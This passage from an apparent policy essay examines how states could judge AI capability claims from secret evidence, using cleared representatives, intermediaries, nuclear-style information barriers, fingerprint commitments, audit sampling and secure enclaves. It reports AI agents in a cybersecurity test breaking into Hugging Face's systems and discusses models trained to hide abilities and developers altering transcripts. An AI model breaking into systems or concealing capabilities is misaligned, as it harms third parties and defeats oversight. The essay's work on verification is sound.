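Access to AI evidence would be easier to control than access to the flu papers. Flu laboratories in many countries needed the exact details for their work, so the list of readers would have been long and hard to police. An outside state mainly needs a judgement about an AI model, which one or two cleared representatives could provide. But if no access system existed when a dangerous result arrived, officials would again have to choose between publishing everything and withholding the details. They eventually published the flu papers but would be much less likely to publish a working cyberattack, so the outside state would have to rely on the developer's account.

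### What can the representative tell the minister?

Suppose the representative tells a minister that a model has crossed the threshold for cyberattacks. The minister must decide whether to order hospitals to disconnect old equipment, which would be expensive and unpopular, but the representative is not allowed to say what the evidence was. Courts face a similar problem with special advocates, cleared lawyers who see secret evidence but generally cannot discuss it with the person they represent.

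The minister can still learn something from hearing only the representative's verdict. How much depends on how often the representative says "crossed" when that is false. Suppose the minister starts with a 30% belief that the model has crossed the threshold, and the representative says "crossed" 90% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false. In 100 such cases, the representative would correctly say "crossed" in 27 of the 30 true ones and wrongly say it in 14 of the 70 false ones. A verdict of "crossed" would therefore be right in 27 of 41 cases, which raises the minister's belief from 30% to about 66%.

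Now suppose the verdict comes from a developer state that wants other countries to support a ban on a foreign rival's model. This state also says "crossed" 90% of the time when the threshold has been crossed, but it says so 60% of the time when it hasn't. Out of 100 cases, that gives 27 true alarms and 42 false ones, so the minister's belief rises only to 27 out of 69, or about 39%.

| Who gives the verdict | Belief before | After "crossed" | After "not crossed" |
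|---|---|---|---|
| Representative (90% when true, 20% when false) | 30% | about 66% | about 5% |
| Interested developer state (90% and 60%) | 30% | about 39% | about 10% |

The difference can change the minister's decision. If disconnecting the equipment costs 50 million euros and would prevent 100 million euros of damage from a model that has crossed the threshold, it is worth doing when the chance that the model has crossed is above 50%. So the minister should act on the representative's warning but not on the developer state's.

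A developer state can also be biased the other way, for example if it wants to protect its own company. Suppose it reports a crossed threshold only 40% of the time when the model has crossed it, and 5% of the time when the model hasn't. Its reassurance should lower the minister's belief that the model has crossed the threshold only from 30% to about 21%. An admission should raise that belief to about 77%, because the developer state rarely reports a crossing that hasn't happened.

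This calculation relies on the representative's error rates, which the minister does not really know. If the false-alarm rate were 40% instead of 20%, the same warning would raise the minister's belief only to about 49%, just below the level that justifies acting. A few real cases would not reveal the rate, but the government could estimate it better by testing candidates on old evaluation files for models whose abilities are now well understood.

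The state could also send two readers. If their errors were independent, two "crossed" verdicts would raise the minister's belief that the threshold had been crossed to about 90%. In practice both would probably read the same file, and if the developer had left out an important transcript, both could make the same mistake. The second reader would be more useful after drawing a separate sample and reaching a verdict before speaking to the first.

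The representative should also be able to report more than one word. The two governments could agree in advance on harmless facts that may always go home:

- the representative's confidence in the verdict, as a percentage;
- whether the score was still rising when the test stopped;
- the number of attempts and the computing budget;
- what the representative asked to see, and what the host refused.

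These facts would let the minister's advisers question the verdict without learning how to carry out an attack.

Clearing a few people at home would help more. The minister, a technical adviser and perhaps a senior member of parliament could hear the secret reasons in a secure room and challenge them. The chemical precedent permits this in principle, because the requesting government is allowed to receive what its observer learns. A developer state could reasonably insist on withholding the most dangerous material, such as a working jailbreak, since the minister does not need it to judge the evidence.

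### Vetoes, rivals and a shared list

The host will want a veto over nominees, sometimes with good reason, since a nominee may have links to an intelligence service or a competing AI company. But a host could also reject the most capable evaluator on the list and accept a diplomat with no technical training. If its reasons are secret, the host need not explain them, so the outside state cannot tell whether the objection was honest.

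Recording every refusal, as in chemical inspections, would make abuse more visible. One refusal is weak evidence of abuse, but a host that turned down six machine-learning specialists and accepted every generalist would need to explain why. The treaty could also limit how often a host may refuse, or give the outside state extra reading time for its second choice.

Sending a cleared representative is harder between rivals. The United States and China are unlikely to accept each other's security clearances, and each may distrust an official from a third country who has worked closely with the other. More vetting would not help much, because each side fears what the other government might order its official to do. The Chemical Weapons Convention partly addresses this by letting a state choose an observer from a third country. A government could send, for example, a Swiss or Brazilian expert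 whom the host trusts more than that government's own officials.

Sending a foreign expert would complicate responsibility for leaks. The requesting state would still have to answer for the expert, but it might be unable to prosecute them once they had gone home. The expert's own government would need to agree beforehand to prosecute any leak.

A shared list of vetted experts would settle many of these arguments before a dispute began. The OPCW already has such a list for its inspectors. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *General Rules of Verification*, OPCW staff sent every member the proposed inspectors' names, nationalities and qualifications, and each member had 30 days to accept or reject each one. A rejected inspector may not work in the country that objected but can still work elsewhere. Once notified of an inspection, a country cannot remove an accepted inspector from the team.

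For AI, each member could nominate one or two experts, and hosts could object only when the list was drawn up or renewed. Even so, if a file contained information from several governments, their combined objections could leave few experts eligible to see it. If five governments each rejected a random fifth of a 40-name list, only about 13 people would be acceptable to all five. The list would therefore need to be long, or each government would need to reject few names.

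Even with a list of experts, some authority still has to vet them, which is difficult. Rivals might accept a check by a third country or the treaty's secretariat, but neither could investigate an expert's past as thoroughly as the expert's own government could. Hosts might therefore show listed experts less than they would show an ally's official. A widely accepted expert could still read the scores and methods while an ally's official reads the transcripts.

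An outside state that used the list would lose some control over its representative, because the expert might be a foreigner who also expected to work for other governments. The state could recover some control by choosing the expert, writing the questions and receiving the report directly. The expert should also have to disclose any income from AI companies and wait a few years before working for any AI company whose files he or she has read.

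## Can a trusted intermediary judge on behalf of states?

When two governments will not admit each other's representatives, both may still accept a trusted intermediary who works for neither and can report to every outside state. The IAEA secretariat, which has a large permanent staff, does this for nuclear material, but a single official or a small non-profit can also do it.

An intermediary needs a mandate that the developer and its government cannot withdraw when the findings become awkward. It needs all the evidence and people skilled enough to notice if any is missing. Its report must give reasons so that ministers can question its verdict. It must also be free to tell governments when someone refused it access, or they may assume it saw everything.

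### The Ombudsperson for a terrorism sanctions list

The UN Security Council keeps a list of people and groups that it associates with ISIL (also called Islamic State) and Al-Qaida. Every country must freeze their assets and bar the listed people from entering. A committee of all 15 Council members decides who goes on the list. It often acts on intelligence that the proposing government will not show to the person concerned or to most of the committee.

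In 2001 a UN Security Council committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its sanctions list. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the EU measure that froze his assets, because nobody had told him what the evidence against him was. In December 2009 the Security Council created the office of Ombudsperson to review requests for removal from the list. Kadi applied, and the committee removed him in October 2012.

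The UN Secretary-General appoints the Ombudsperson, whom the United Nations describes as "independent and impartial". Holders of the post have been judges. Malanjum, a former chief justice of Malaysia, reports to the Council on the office's work every six months (Malanjum, 2025).

A listed person sends the Ombudsperson a petition. The Ombudsperson spends four months collecting information from governments and UN experts, then two months in dialogue with the petitioner, usually including an interview. Either stage can run two months longer. The Ombudsperson then decides whether the information gives "a reasonable and credible basis" for keeping the person on the list today, regardless of whether the original decision to list them was sound. The Ombudsperson sends the committee a detailed report with a recommendation.

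Some of the information may be classified, and no government has to show it to the Ombudsperson. The office therefore negotiates access with one country at a time. It had 19 agreements or arrangements, according to a report by the United Nations (2017). Fourteen were with European countries, and the others were with Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, New Zealand and the United States. Russia had none, and neither did China or any other country in Asia or Africa, although many of the people on the list come from those two continents.

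The Ombudsperson may not share classified material with the committee unless the government that supplied it consents, so committee members can receive a recommendation based partly on evidence they have not seen. If they are outside the committee, the country that proposed the listing and the petitioner's country of nationality or residence can ask for a copy of the report, but the committee must approve the request and may require redactions (United Nations, 2016). The committee approved all five requests in that reporting period.

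Until 2011, removing a name required the agreement of all 15 members, so one government could keep a person on the list whatever the Ombudsperson found. The Security Council then changed the rule so that when the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the sanctions end 60 days after the committee finishes considering the report, unless all 15 members agree to keep them. One member can still have the question sent to the Council, in which case the sanctions continue until the Council decides.

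The United Nations (2024) reported that 102 cases had completed the process. The committee denied 31 requests and granted 71, about 70%, which took 66 people and 28 organisations or companies off the list. This suggests that an independent reading of the evidence did not support many of the entries. The 70% rate can't be applied to the whole list, because people with a strong case have more reason to apply, and some applicants had cut their ties with the group since being listed.

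### Is the Ombudsperson independent enough?

Lawyers mainly object that the Ombudsperson only makes recommendations, and a political body makes the final decision. Ben Emmerson, then the UN's special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, argued in 2012 that the procedure still fell short of international standards of fair process and that the Ombudsperson's decisions should be final. The EU's highest court reached a similar view in 2013 and held that European judges must keep reviewing the sanctions themselves. Even the UN Security Council (2015) acknowledged "challenges, both legal and otherwise" to the measures.

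Defenders point out that when the first Ombudsperson, Kimberly Prost, left in 2015, the committee had not overturned any of her recommendations. They also argue that governments would show an official classified material that they would never give to a court. Both points are fair, but the committee's power to overrule can influence a recommendation even if the committee never uses it. Outsiders can't check whether this happens because the full reports are confidential.

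The terms of employment are a more practical weakness. For years the UN hired the Ombudsperson as a consultant, with less job security than ordinary officials have, and the Secretariat controlled the office's staff and budget. Daniel Kipfer Fasciati, a Swiss judge who held the post, resigned in 2021 over the lack of institutional independence. The Council has repeatedly asked the Secretary-General to make sure the office can work independently, but these requests protect the office less than a fixed term and a separate budget would. An AI intermediary should have both from the start.

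The procedure partly corrects what looks like its worst flaw, that governments can choose whether to share their evidence. The Ombudsperson can rely only on the information governments provide, so a government that wants to keep someone under sanctions weakens its own case by withholding evidence. An AI treaty could work the same way by treating a claim that a model is below a capability threshold as unproven until the intermediary has seen the evidence for it. A developer that withheld evidence would then face a delay.

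Letting the intermediary's recommendations stand by default would also be useful, but developer states would probably resist it. If only a unanimous vote could overturn a finding that a model had crossed a threshold, the developer state would need the support of every rival, so in practice the finding would be final. A two-thirds vote to overturn might be easier to negotiate, and would still stop a single powerful government from blocking the finding. The process would also have to be much faster than a sanctions petition, which takes at least eight months.

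### Special advocates and the gist

A special advocate argues for one side, whereas the Ombudsperson weighs the evidence for both. In British immigration and national security cases, a judge may hear secret evidence in a closed session without the person it concerns or that person's lawyers. A special advocate, who is a barrister with a security clearance, attends instead. The advocate can question the government's witnesses, challenge its conclusions and argue that it should disclose more.

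Before reading the secret evidence, the advocate can talk freely with the person. Afterwards, the advocate needs the court's permission to discuss the case with them, and the government hears about the request. The person can still send written messages, but the advocate can do little more than acknowledge them. Suppose the secret file places a man at a meeting in Leeds on 4 May. He may have a hospital record that proves he was elsewhere, but the advocate can't ask him where he was that day.

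The European Court of Human Rights dealt with this problem in *A and Others v United Kingdom* (2009), a case about foreign terrorism suspects whom Britain had detained without trial. The court accepted that governments may keep evidence secret, but held that a special advocate is of little use unless the detainee knows enough about the allegations to give the advocate effective instructions. It held that a hearing was unfair if the detainee saw only general assertions and the decision rested mainly on secret evidence.

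The court applied this test to each detainee separately. It accepted the process for those who had received specific allegations, such as buying particular equipment or meeting named suspects at stated times and places. It found the process unfair for two men who knew they were accused of raising money for terrorism but had not seen the evidence linking the money to terrorism. They could explain the payments but had no way to challenge the alleged link.

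A summary of this kind is called a gist. Later in 2009 Britain's highest court applied the same rule to control orders, which restricted suspects' movements and contacts. The government then had to disclose more or give up some of the orders. In 2013 the EU's highest court required authorities that exclude an EU citizen on security grounds to tell the person at least the essence of the reasons. But the duty depends on what is at stake. In 2011 the UK Supreme Court held that an immigration officer suing over the loss of his security clearance had no automatic right to a gist.

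Most of Britain's special advocates told the government in 2011 that closed hearings were inherently unfair. They complained, among other things, that in practice they could not call their own expert witnesses. An advocate for outside states in an AI case would need machine-learning specialists with security clearances, since a lawyer alone could not tell whether a model failed a task because its tools were broken.

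The limit on questions would also be a problem in AI cases. After reading the transcripts, an intermediary might want to ask a health ministry whether its hospitals still use a certain program, but the question would reveal which program the model had learned to attack. The intermediary could instead ask which of 30 common programs the hospitals use, and include that program in the list. A court could not easily do the same with a list of 30 meetings, because each invented meeting might look like another accusation.

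### How little could a gist of an AI evaluation contain?

A gist that said only "The model presents a serious cyber risk" would fail the European court's test. An outside state could not dispute it or know whom to warn. Sharing the full transcripts, however, would reveal working attacks. An acceptable gist must at least include every fact that could change the verdict, but it can leave out the facts that only an attacker needs.

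For the invented test of 40 cyber tasks described earlier, it might run like this:

*The threshold is half of a set of tasks that involve attacks on company networks. With the developer's usual tools, the model fell short. With better tools and a larger computing budget, it passed, by a margin small enough to be due to chance. Its score was still rising when the test stopped. The assessors read all the transcripts except those for three tasks, which the developer withheld.*

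The gist leaves out the exact scores, the tools, the software under attack and the methods. Leaving out more would make it harder for the reader to judge. The remarks on tools, computing budget and chance have to stay because, as the earlier calculations showed, any of them could change the verdict. The last sentence of the gist shows the reader how far the assessors depended on the developer.

A state accused of something, such as secretly training a model, needs a fuller summary of the confidential evidence than a state that receives a warning. It should learn at least the site, the approximate dates and the kind of evidence, such as electricity records or a witness, so that it can produce its own records or let inspectors in. If even those facts would expose a source, the treaty body should not penalize the state on that evidence alone.

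### What METR saw at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was putting through a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to study how the agents behaved and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is one of the most detailed public accounts of what an outside evaluator could and could not see inside a frontier company.

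Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had agreed on seven questions, including one added by OpenAI, about the models involved, their instructions, and the agents' actions and reasoning. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in and the quality of the company's own investigation.

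The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the access METR called for shortly before the work began. METR got only part of that access.

| What METR wanted for such investigations | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| To run every model involved | It could run GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model that was mainly involved |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them missing small parts |
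| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, since the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |

OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the main model and closed it even to its own researchers. That was a sensible precaution after such an incident, but it prevented METR from testing whether the model would do the same again.

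METR's visit was planned to last two days, and OpenAI had selected about 285 transcripts for it by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the limits of this material in its draft reports, OpenAI invited the team back twice and gave it 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a broader search. Without the return visits, METR would have depended on OpenAI's first selection. METR then took 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to trace each one to a transcript. It concluded that the agents in its set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. An AI treaty should copy this check, because it lets an intermediary test whether the developer has handed over a fair selection.

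Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too long for three people to read, so the team gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. METR warned that Sol made mistakes, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and might have misled the team without their noticing. Sol had also taken part in the incident. A treaty body should have a different company's model repeat at least part of such an analysis, even though OpenAI would have to let a competitor's model process its data in a sealed environment.

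OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, and METR included others as marked paraphrases. METR opened the report by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on the risks from AI agents inside four companies, has a similar statement. So METR can tell readers that something important is missing, even when it can't tell them what. METR (2025) also tried to mark each place where confidential evidence had influenced its review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by AI models.

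METR has had less freedom at other times. It tested GPT-5 in 2025 under a non-disclosure agreement, and METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) explains that OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that its measurements in that test were not misleading. These answers are useful if lying has consequences, but an outside state would want to know which conclusions depended on them.

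METR took no payment for the Hugging Face investigation, although it used about $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models. The credits are a small concern, because METR could use them only for the work, but its need for future access is a bigger one. METR stood by its conclusions, but acknowledged that it relies on good relations with companies and that the fear of discouraging them from inviting investigators had affected its judgement calls in drafting and redaction. This admission makes METR more credible than an evaluator that claimed to feel no pressure, but it also shows why an intermediary should not need a company's invitation to investigate.

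No law required OpenAI to invite anyone. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), judged that existing laws in California, Illinois and New York were unlikely to compel answers about the break-in, which probably fell below their reporting thresholds. Even when those laws apply, they require little more than a summary.

### The dispute over talking to METR

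On 1 October 2026, about five weeks after METR published its report, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact.

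OpenAI maintains that the three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the incident. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes a company statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI has not made the specific violations public.

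Korbak said OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that it dismissed him because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company's stated reason for dismissing her was that she had opened an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. In a joint letter, the three wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

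The public evidence does not show who is right. The three describe different reasons, so one explanation may not fit them all. An employer can have good reason to keep personnel matters private, and a researcher can break a disclosure rule while doing useful safety work. But even if OpenAI acted properly, the dismissals could discourage staff from speaking to evaluators, because other employees cannot tell which disclosures were allowed.

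An intermediary depends on talking with a company's employees, who can explain how a dataset was built and mention that another one exists. The access agreement should therefore name the subjects employees may discuss and the material they may show, and protect them if they stay within those terms. If a company removes an employee who was helping the intermediary, it should have to give the intermediary its reasons in confidence. The company could still punish a real leak, and the intermediary could tell governments whether the company's explanation was plausible.

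### Why three assessors may be little better than one

States can reduce the risk of a mistaken judgment by appointing several intermediaries. Suppose three assessors examine a model that has a dangerous capability, and each has a 20% chance of missing it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%.

If all three assessors use the developer's own test setup, broken tools or too small a computing budget will make the model fail all three assessments. When nearly every miss has a shared cause like this, all three assessors miss the capability almost 20% of the time. The second and third reports then increase confidence but add almost no information.

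Real cases would fall in between. In the table, each assessor still misses the capability 20% of the time, but a varying part of that 20% comes from a fault in the shared setup that makes all three miss it.

| Chance of a fault in the shared setup | Chance that all three miss the capability |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8% |
| 5% | about 5% |
| 10% | about 10% |
| 18% | about 18% |
| 20% | 20% |

Even a 5% chance of a shared fault makes it almost seven times as likely that all three assessors will miss a danger as it would be if they were independent. Adding a fourth or fifth assessor hardly helps, because the chance that they all miss it can't fall below the chance of the shared fault.

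Suppose the minister in the earlier example again thinks there is a 30% chance that the capability is present, and the assessors never report a capability that is absent. If three independent assessors all find nothing, her estimate should fall to about 0.3%. If they all relied on the same setup, it should fall only to about 8%, the same as after a single report. She might reasonably leave old hospital equipment connected in the first case and disconnect it in the second.

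Independence also makes false alarms more likely if any single alarm is enough to trigger action. If three independent assessors each wrongly report a capability 10% of the time, at least one will do so about 27% of the time. A treaty could let one alarm trigger further testing and require two for a ban.

At least one of the three assessors should build its own tools and choose its own tasks. Someone should also check whether the assessors are independent. A treaty body could give them 50 test models, each trained to hide a known ability. If each assessor misses ten and their mistakes are independent, all three would, on average, have fewer than one missed model in common. If they all miss the same eight, they share a weakness, and governments should give their three verdicts little more weight than one.

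## Can a state check a claim without seeing the evidence?

Cleared representatives and trusted intermediaries have to read secret evidence before they can report on it. A technical check doesn't require anyone to read it, because equipment or software gives both sides only the type of answer they agreed to share.

Arms control researchers developed this idea for nuclear warheads. A country that promises to dismantle a warhead has to convince inspectors that a sealed container holds a real one. The country won't open the container because the warhead's design is a military secret. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids its nuclear-armed members to help other countries make nuclear weapons, so the country could not lawfully show the design to most foreign inspectors.

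### A pass or a fail

A radiation detector can identify plutonium inside a closed container, but its full readings would also reveal secrets such as the exact mix of isotopes (forms of the metal with different atomic weights). The inspected state therefore puts an information barrier between the detector and the inspector. The barrier compares the readings with limits that both sides agreed on beforehand and shows only a pass or a fail.

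The United States, Russia and the IAEA designed a system of this kind in the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002. Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the project, recalls in *The Trilateral Initiative* that they first looked for a measurement that could not pick up anything secret. They found none, so they settled on taking sensitive measurements behind a barrier.

The system checked whether each container held plutonium, whether there was at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240, as in American and Russian weapons, and whether the mass was above an agreed minimum. The three parties chose not to try to prove that the material came from a warhead, because that would have raised much greater security concerns.

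Fixed limits have a weakness that also affects AI thresholds. Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that a host that knows the limits also knows exactly which kinds of cheating will pass. For example, it could remove plutonium from a container as long as the rest stayed above the minimum.

By late 2001 the United States and Russia had nearly completed a model agreement, but the new Bush and Putin administrations were less interested, and the initiative ended the next year. Its working group reported finding no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from carrying out the verification.

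### Can inspectors trust a machine the host supplied?

In 2007, Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, began designing an information barrier with the United Kingdom, which has them. Their prototypes showed a green light if a container held the declared radioactive material and a red light if it did not, then deleted the data.

Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, explains that the inspectors must know the result from such a machine is authentic, while the host must know the machine won't disclose a secret by accident. These needs conflict because a machine brought by the inspectors might contain a hidden recorder, while one supplied by the host might show a green light regardless of what is in the container.

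Norway and the United Kingdom tested their prototypes in June 2009 and described the exercise in *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010). They swapped roles, so Norway played the nuclear-armed host and the United Kingdom sent the inspectors. A cobalt source stood in for the plutonium. The host supplied the equipment used in the secure area, and its staff took the measurements while the inspectors watched. The inspectors did not check whether the equipment was genuine, although both countries recognised that they would have to in a real inspection.

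Their design offers a partial solution. The barrier consists of standard parts in separate modules, and before a measurement the inspectors can ask the host to replace any module. They can take the removed module apart, so a host that had tampered with one would risk the inspectors picking it.

The inspectors also found a cheap way to mark equipment they did not own. They mixed glitter into glue, put it on the host's seals and photographed the random pattern. If the host had swapped a seal, the glitter would not have matched the photograph.

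The barrier showed a green light all four times the inspectors used it, and they reported high confidence that the declared object had passed through the whole process. But none of their methods could confirm that the object was originally a bomb. The two governments call this the "initialization problem". A lump of the right plutonium that had never been in a weapon could also have produced a green light.

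A second exercise, in December 2010, went worse. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes how Britain, now the host, put security first and answered requests rather than volunteering information. Britain withheld the building plans and would not discuss how the container was made. Without these facts, the detector was much less useful to the Norwegian inspectors. They could not tell whether the host could fool it, and they left without a suitable plan for using it.

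The partners later tested the barrier on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland and improved its accuracy. They wrote two versions of the software, partly to learn which would be easier to check. In 2015 they still described the barrier as a research tool. In a separate American and British exercise in 2010 and 2011, participants' confidence "could be easily disrupted", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*.

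### Comparing two warheads without measuring either

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposed a way to avoid recording the secret at all. A zero-knowledge protocol is a procedure that convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Their earlier paper explains the principle with marbles. Alice has two small bags and wants to prove to Bob that they contain the same number of marbles, without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. In each pair, she puts the same large, random number of marbles into both buckets. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that she has done this honestly. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the marbles in both. If the totals match, the bags held the same number. Bob can't work out how many marbles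 came from a bag, because he doesn't know how many were already in the bucket.

The warhead version uses neutrons instead of marbles:

1. The two sides agree on a reference warhead that both accept as genuine.
2. The host secretly loads two sets of detectors with the "negative" of the reference warhead's neutron image.
3. The inspector chooses at random which set to put behind the reference warhead and which to put behind the item under test.
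4. A beam of neutrons passes through each object and adds its image to the negative.
5. The inspector reads both sets. If the objects match, each set shows the same even count it would show if nothing had stood in the beam.

Suppose the even count is 5,000, and at one point the reference warhead lets 1,200 neutrons through. The host loads 3,800 into the detector there, so a genuine warhead brings the total to about 5,000, while a dummy that lets 1,700 through brings it to about 5,500. Chance alone typically moves the count by about 71, the square root of 5,000, so a difference of 500 stands out.

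A dishonest host could load one set with a negative made for the dummy, but it would have to guess which set the inspector will put behind the dummy, and it would guess wrong half the time. Glaser (2015) gives the inspector's confidence as 50% after one round and 95% after five. The exact figure for five rounds is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%.

In computer simulations of the earlier design, the method detected the removal of 800 grams of plutonium. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, 2016) then demonstrated the method in a laboratory with real detectors. The secret is safe only if the objects match, because when the objects differ, the final image shows some of their features. An honest host could therefore expose part of its design by loading the detectors wrongly.

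The method also depends on the reference warhead being real. Inspectors could choose one themselves from a deployed missile, since a country is unlikely to rely on missiles armed with dummies.

### Fixing the AI file before the argument starts

Commitments are the simplest of these tools for AI. A developer runs a file through a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters called a fingerprint. Anyone who has the file can repeat the calculation. If the hash function is good, nobody has a practical way to recover the file from its fingerprint or to make a different file with the same fingerprint.

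Before a test, the developer would send every member state the fingerprints of the model, the questions, the scoring rule, the computing budget and the threshold. After each run, it would send the fingerprint of the transcript. If a dispute arose months later, the developer could show the relevant file to a cleared examiner, who would recalculate its fingerprint. This would prevent the developer from seeing a score of 24 and then claiming that the threshold had always been 25.

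Short files need extra protection. If a file contained only a score out of 40, an outsider could calculate the fingerprints of all 41 possible scores and see which one matched. The developer prevents this by adding a long random number to the file and keeping that number secret until it discloses the file.

Commitments are easy to make, and 193 governments could hold the fingerprints without holding anything dangerous. But a fingerprint shows only that a file has not changed since the developer made the fingerprint. A developer could run a test ten times and commit to only the most reassuring set of transcripts. It should therefore have to announce each run in advance and account for all of them, including those that crashed.

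### An audit of 200 test runs

Suppose a developer sends out fingerprints of the transcripts from 200 runs, the same number as in the cyber test described earlier, then alters 20 of the transcripts to make successful attacks look like failures. Because the transcripts contain working attacks, the developer will open only 20 of the 200 to an auditor. An altered transcript no longer matches its fingerprint, so the auditor needs to open only one altered transcript to discover the fraud.

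There are C(200,20) ways to choose 20 transcripts from 200. If 20 of the 200 are altered, C(180,20) of those choices contain no altered transcript, so the chance that a random choice includes at least one is 1 − C(180,20)/C(200,20), or about 89%.

The company may not need to alter that many transcripts. With strong elicitation, the model in the cyber test solved 24 tasks, so changing five of them to failures would bring the score below the threshold of 20. If the model had solved each of those five tasks in only one of its five attempts, the company would need to alter only five transcripts.

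| Altered transcripts | Chance of finding one if the auditor opens 20 | If the auditor opens 74 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 89% | over 99% |
| 5 | about 41% | about 90% |
| 1 | 10% | 37% |

States should therefore base the sample size on the smallest amount of cheating that would change the verdict. Similarly, the Trilateral Initiative's working group assumed that a loss of about 1% of the monitored material could matter strategically, and planned its samples around that figure.

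The auditor should draw the sample only after the developer has sent the fingerprints, using random numbers that neither side controls. The audit would still miss transcripts that the developer falsified before fingerprinting them. To catch those, someone has to repeat some of the runs or control the computer that performs them.

### Running a secret test on a secret model

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer whose hardware encrypts the data in memory, so even the computer's owner can't read it. It can serve as an information barrier for software. One party puts in a model, the other puts in a test, and only the agreed result comes out.

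*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how each party can check the enclave before trusting it. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into every chip. The chip uses them to sign a list of fingerprints of the software it is running, and each party compares these with the fingerprints of the software it approved. Each party also sends the chip a fresh random number to include in the signed list, so that nobody can pass off an old list as a new one.

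An evaluation then goes as follows:

1. The developer and the evaluator each submit their code, and each reviews the other's.
2. Both check the signed list of software.
3. The developer sends in the encrypted model, and the evaluator sends in the encrypted questions.
4. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to the recipients they agreed on.
5. The enclave shuts down and erases what it held.

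The code may itself contain trade secrets. A party can black out those parts if software confirms that they use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried the method in 2024 with staff from the UK AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute) and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the trial used harmless stand-ins. GPT-2, an old public model, replaced Anthropic's secret model, and five rows of a public biology dataset replaced the institute's questions. With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the data, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

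Two years later, in August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced tests that involved real secrets. The model tested was Google's proprietary Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used unpublished prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons on subjects including cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear hazards. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts on content that is harmful in Singapore's context. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and that Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses.

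The computing overhead appears to be small. Both technical reports cite the chip maker NVIDIA's figure of under 5%, but neither pilot measured it independently. The 2026 report gives no scores or running times. It identifies legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck.

Singapore's part in the pilots suggests a good way for outside states to use enclaves. A government could write a test based on weaknesses in its own hospital computers, which would be unsafe to reveal to a foreign company. By running the test in an enclave, the government could find out, without telling the developer what the weaknesses are, whether a model can exploit them. The developer also could not train the model to fail those questions.

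### Whom the enclave still asks a state to trust

The usual guarantee is that the cloud company and the chip maker would have to work together to break the secrecy. In the 2026 pilots, Google owned the model, ran the cloud, and supplied the services that signed and verified the report on the enclave's software. AVERI also could not inspect all of Google's code for running the model, because some of it was proprietary. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement, which was reasonable for a first trial. A government that suspected the developer of cheating should ask for a different cloud company and an independent check of the software.

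Not every government would need its own experts for that check. If the software is public and always builds into an identical file, anyone can rebuild it and compare fingerprints. A single honest team that finds a mismatch can warn everyone by publishing it. The pilots did not fully meet this standard because outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly.

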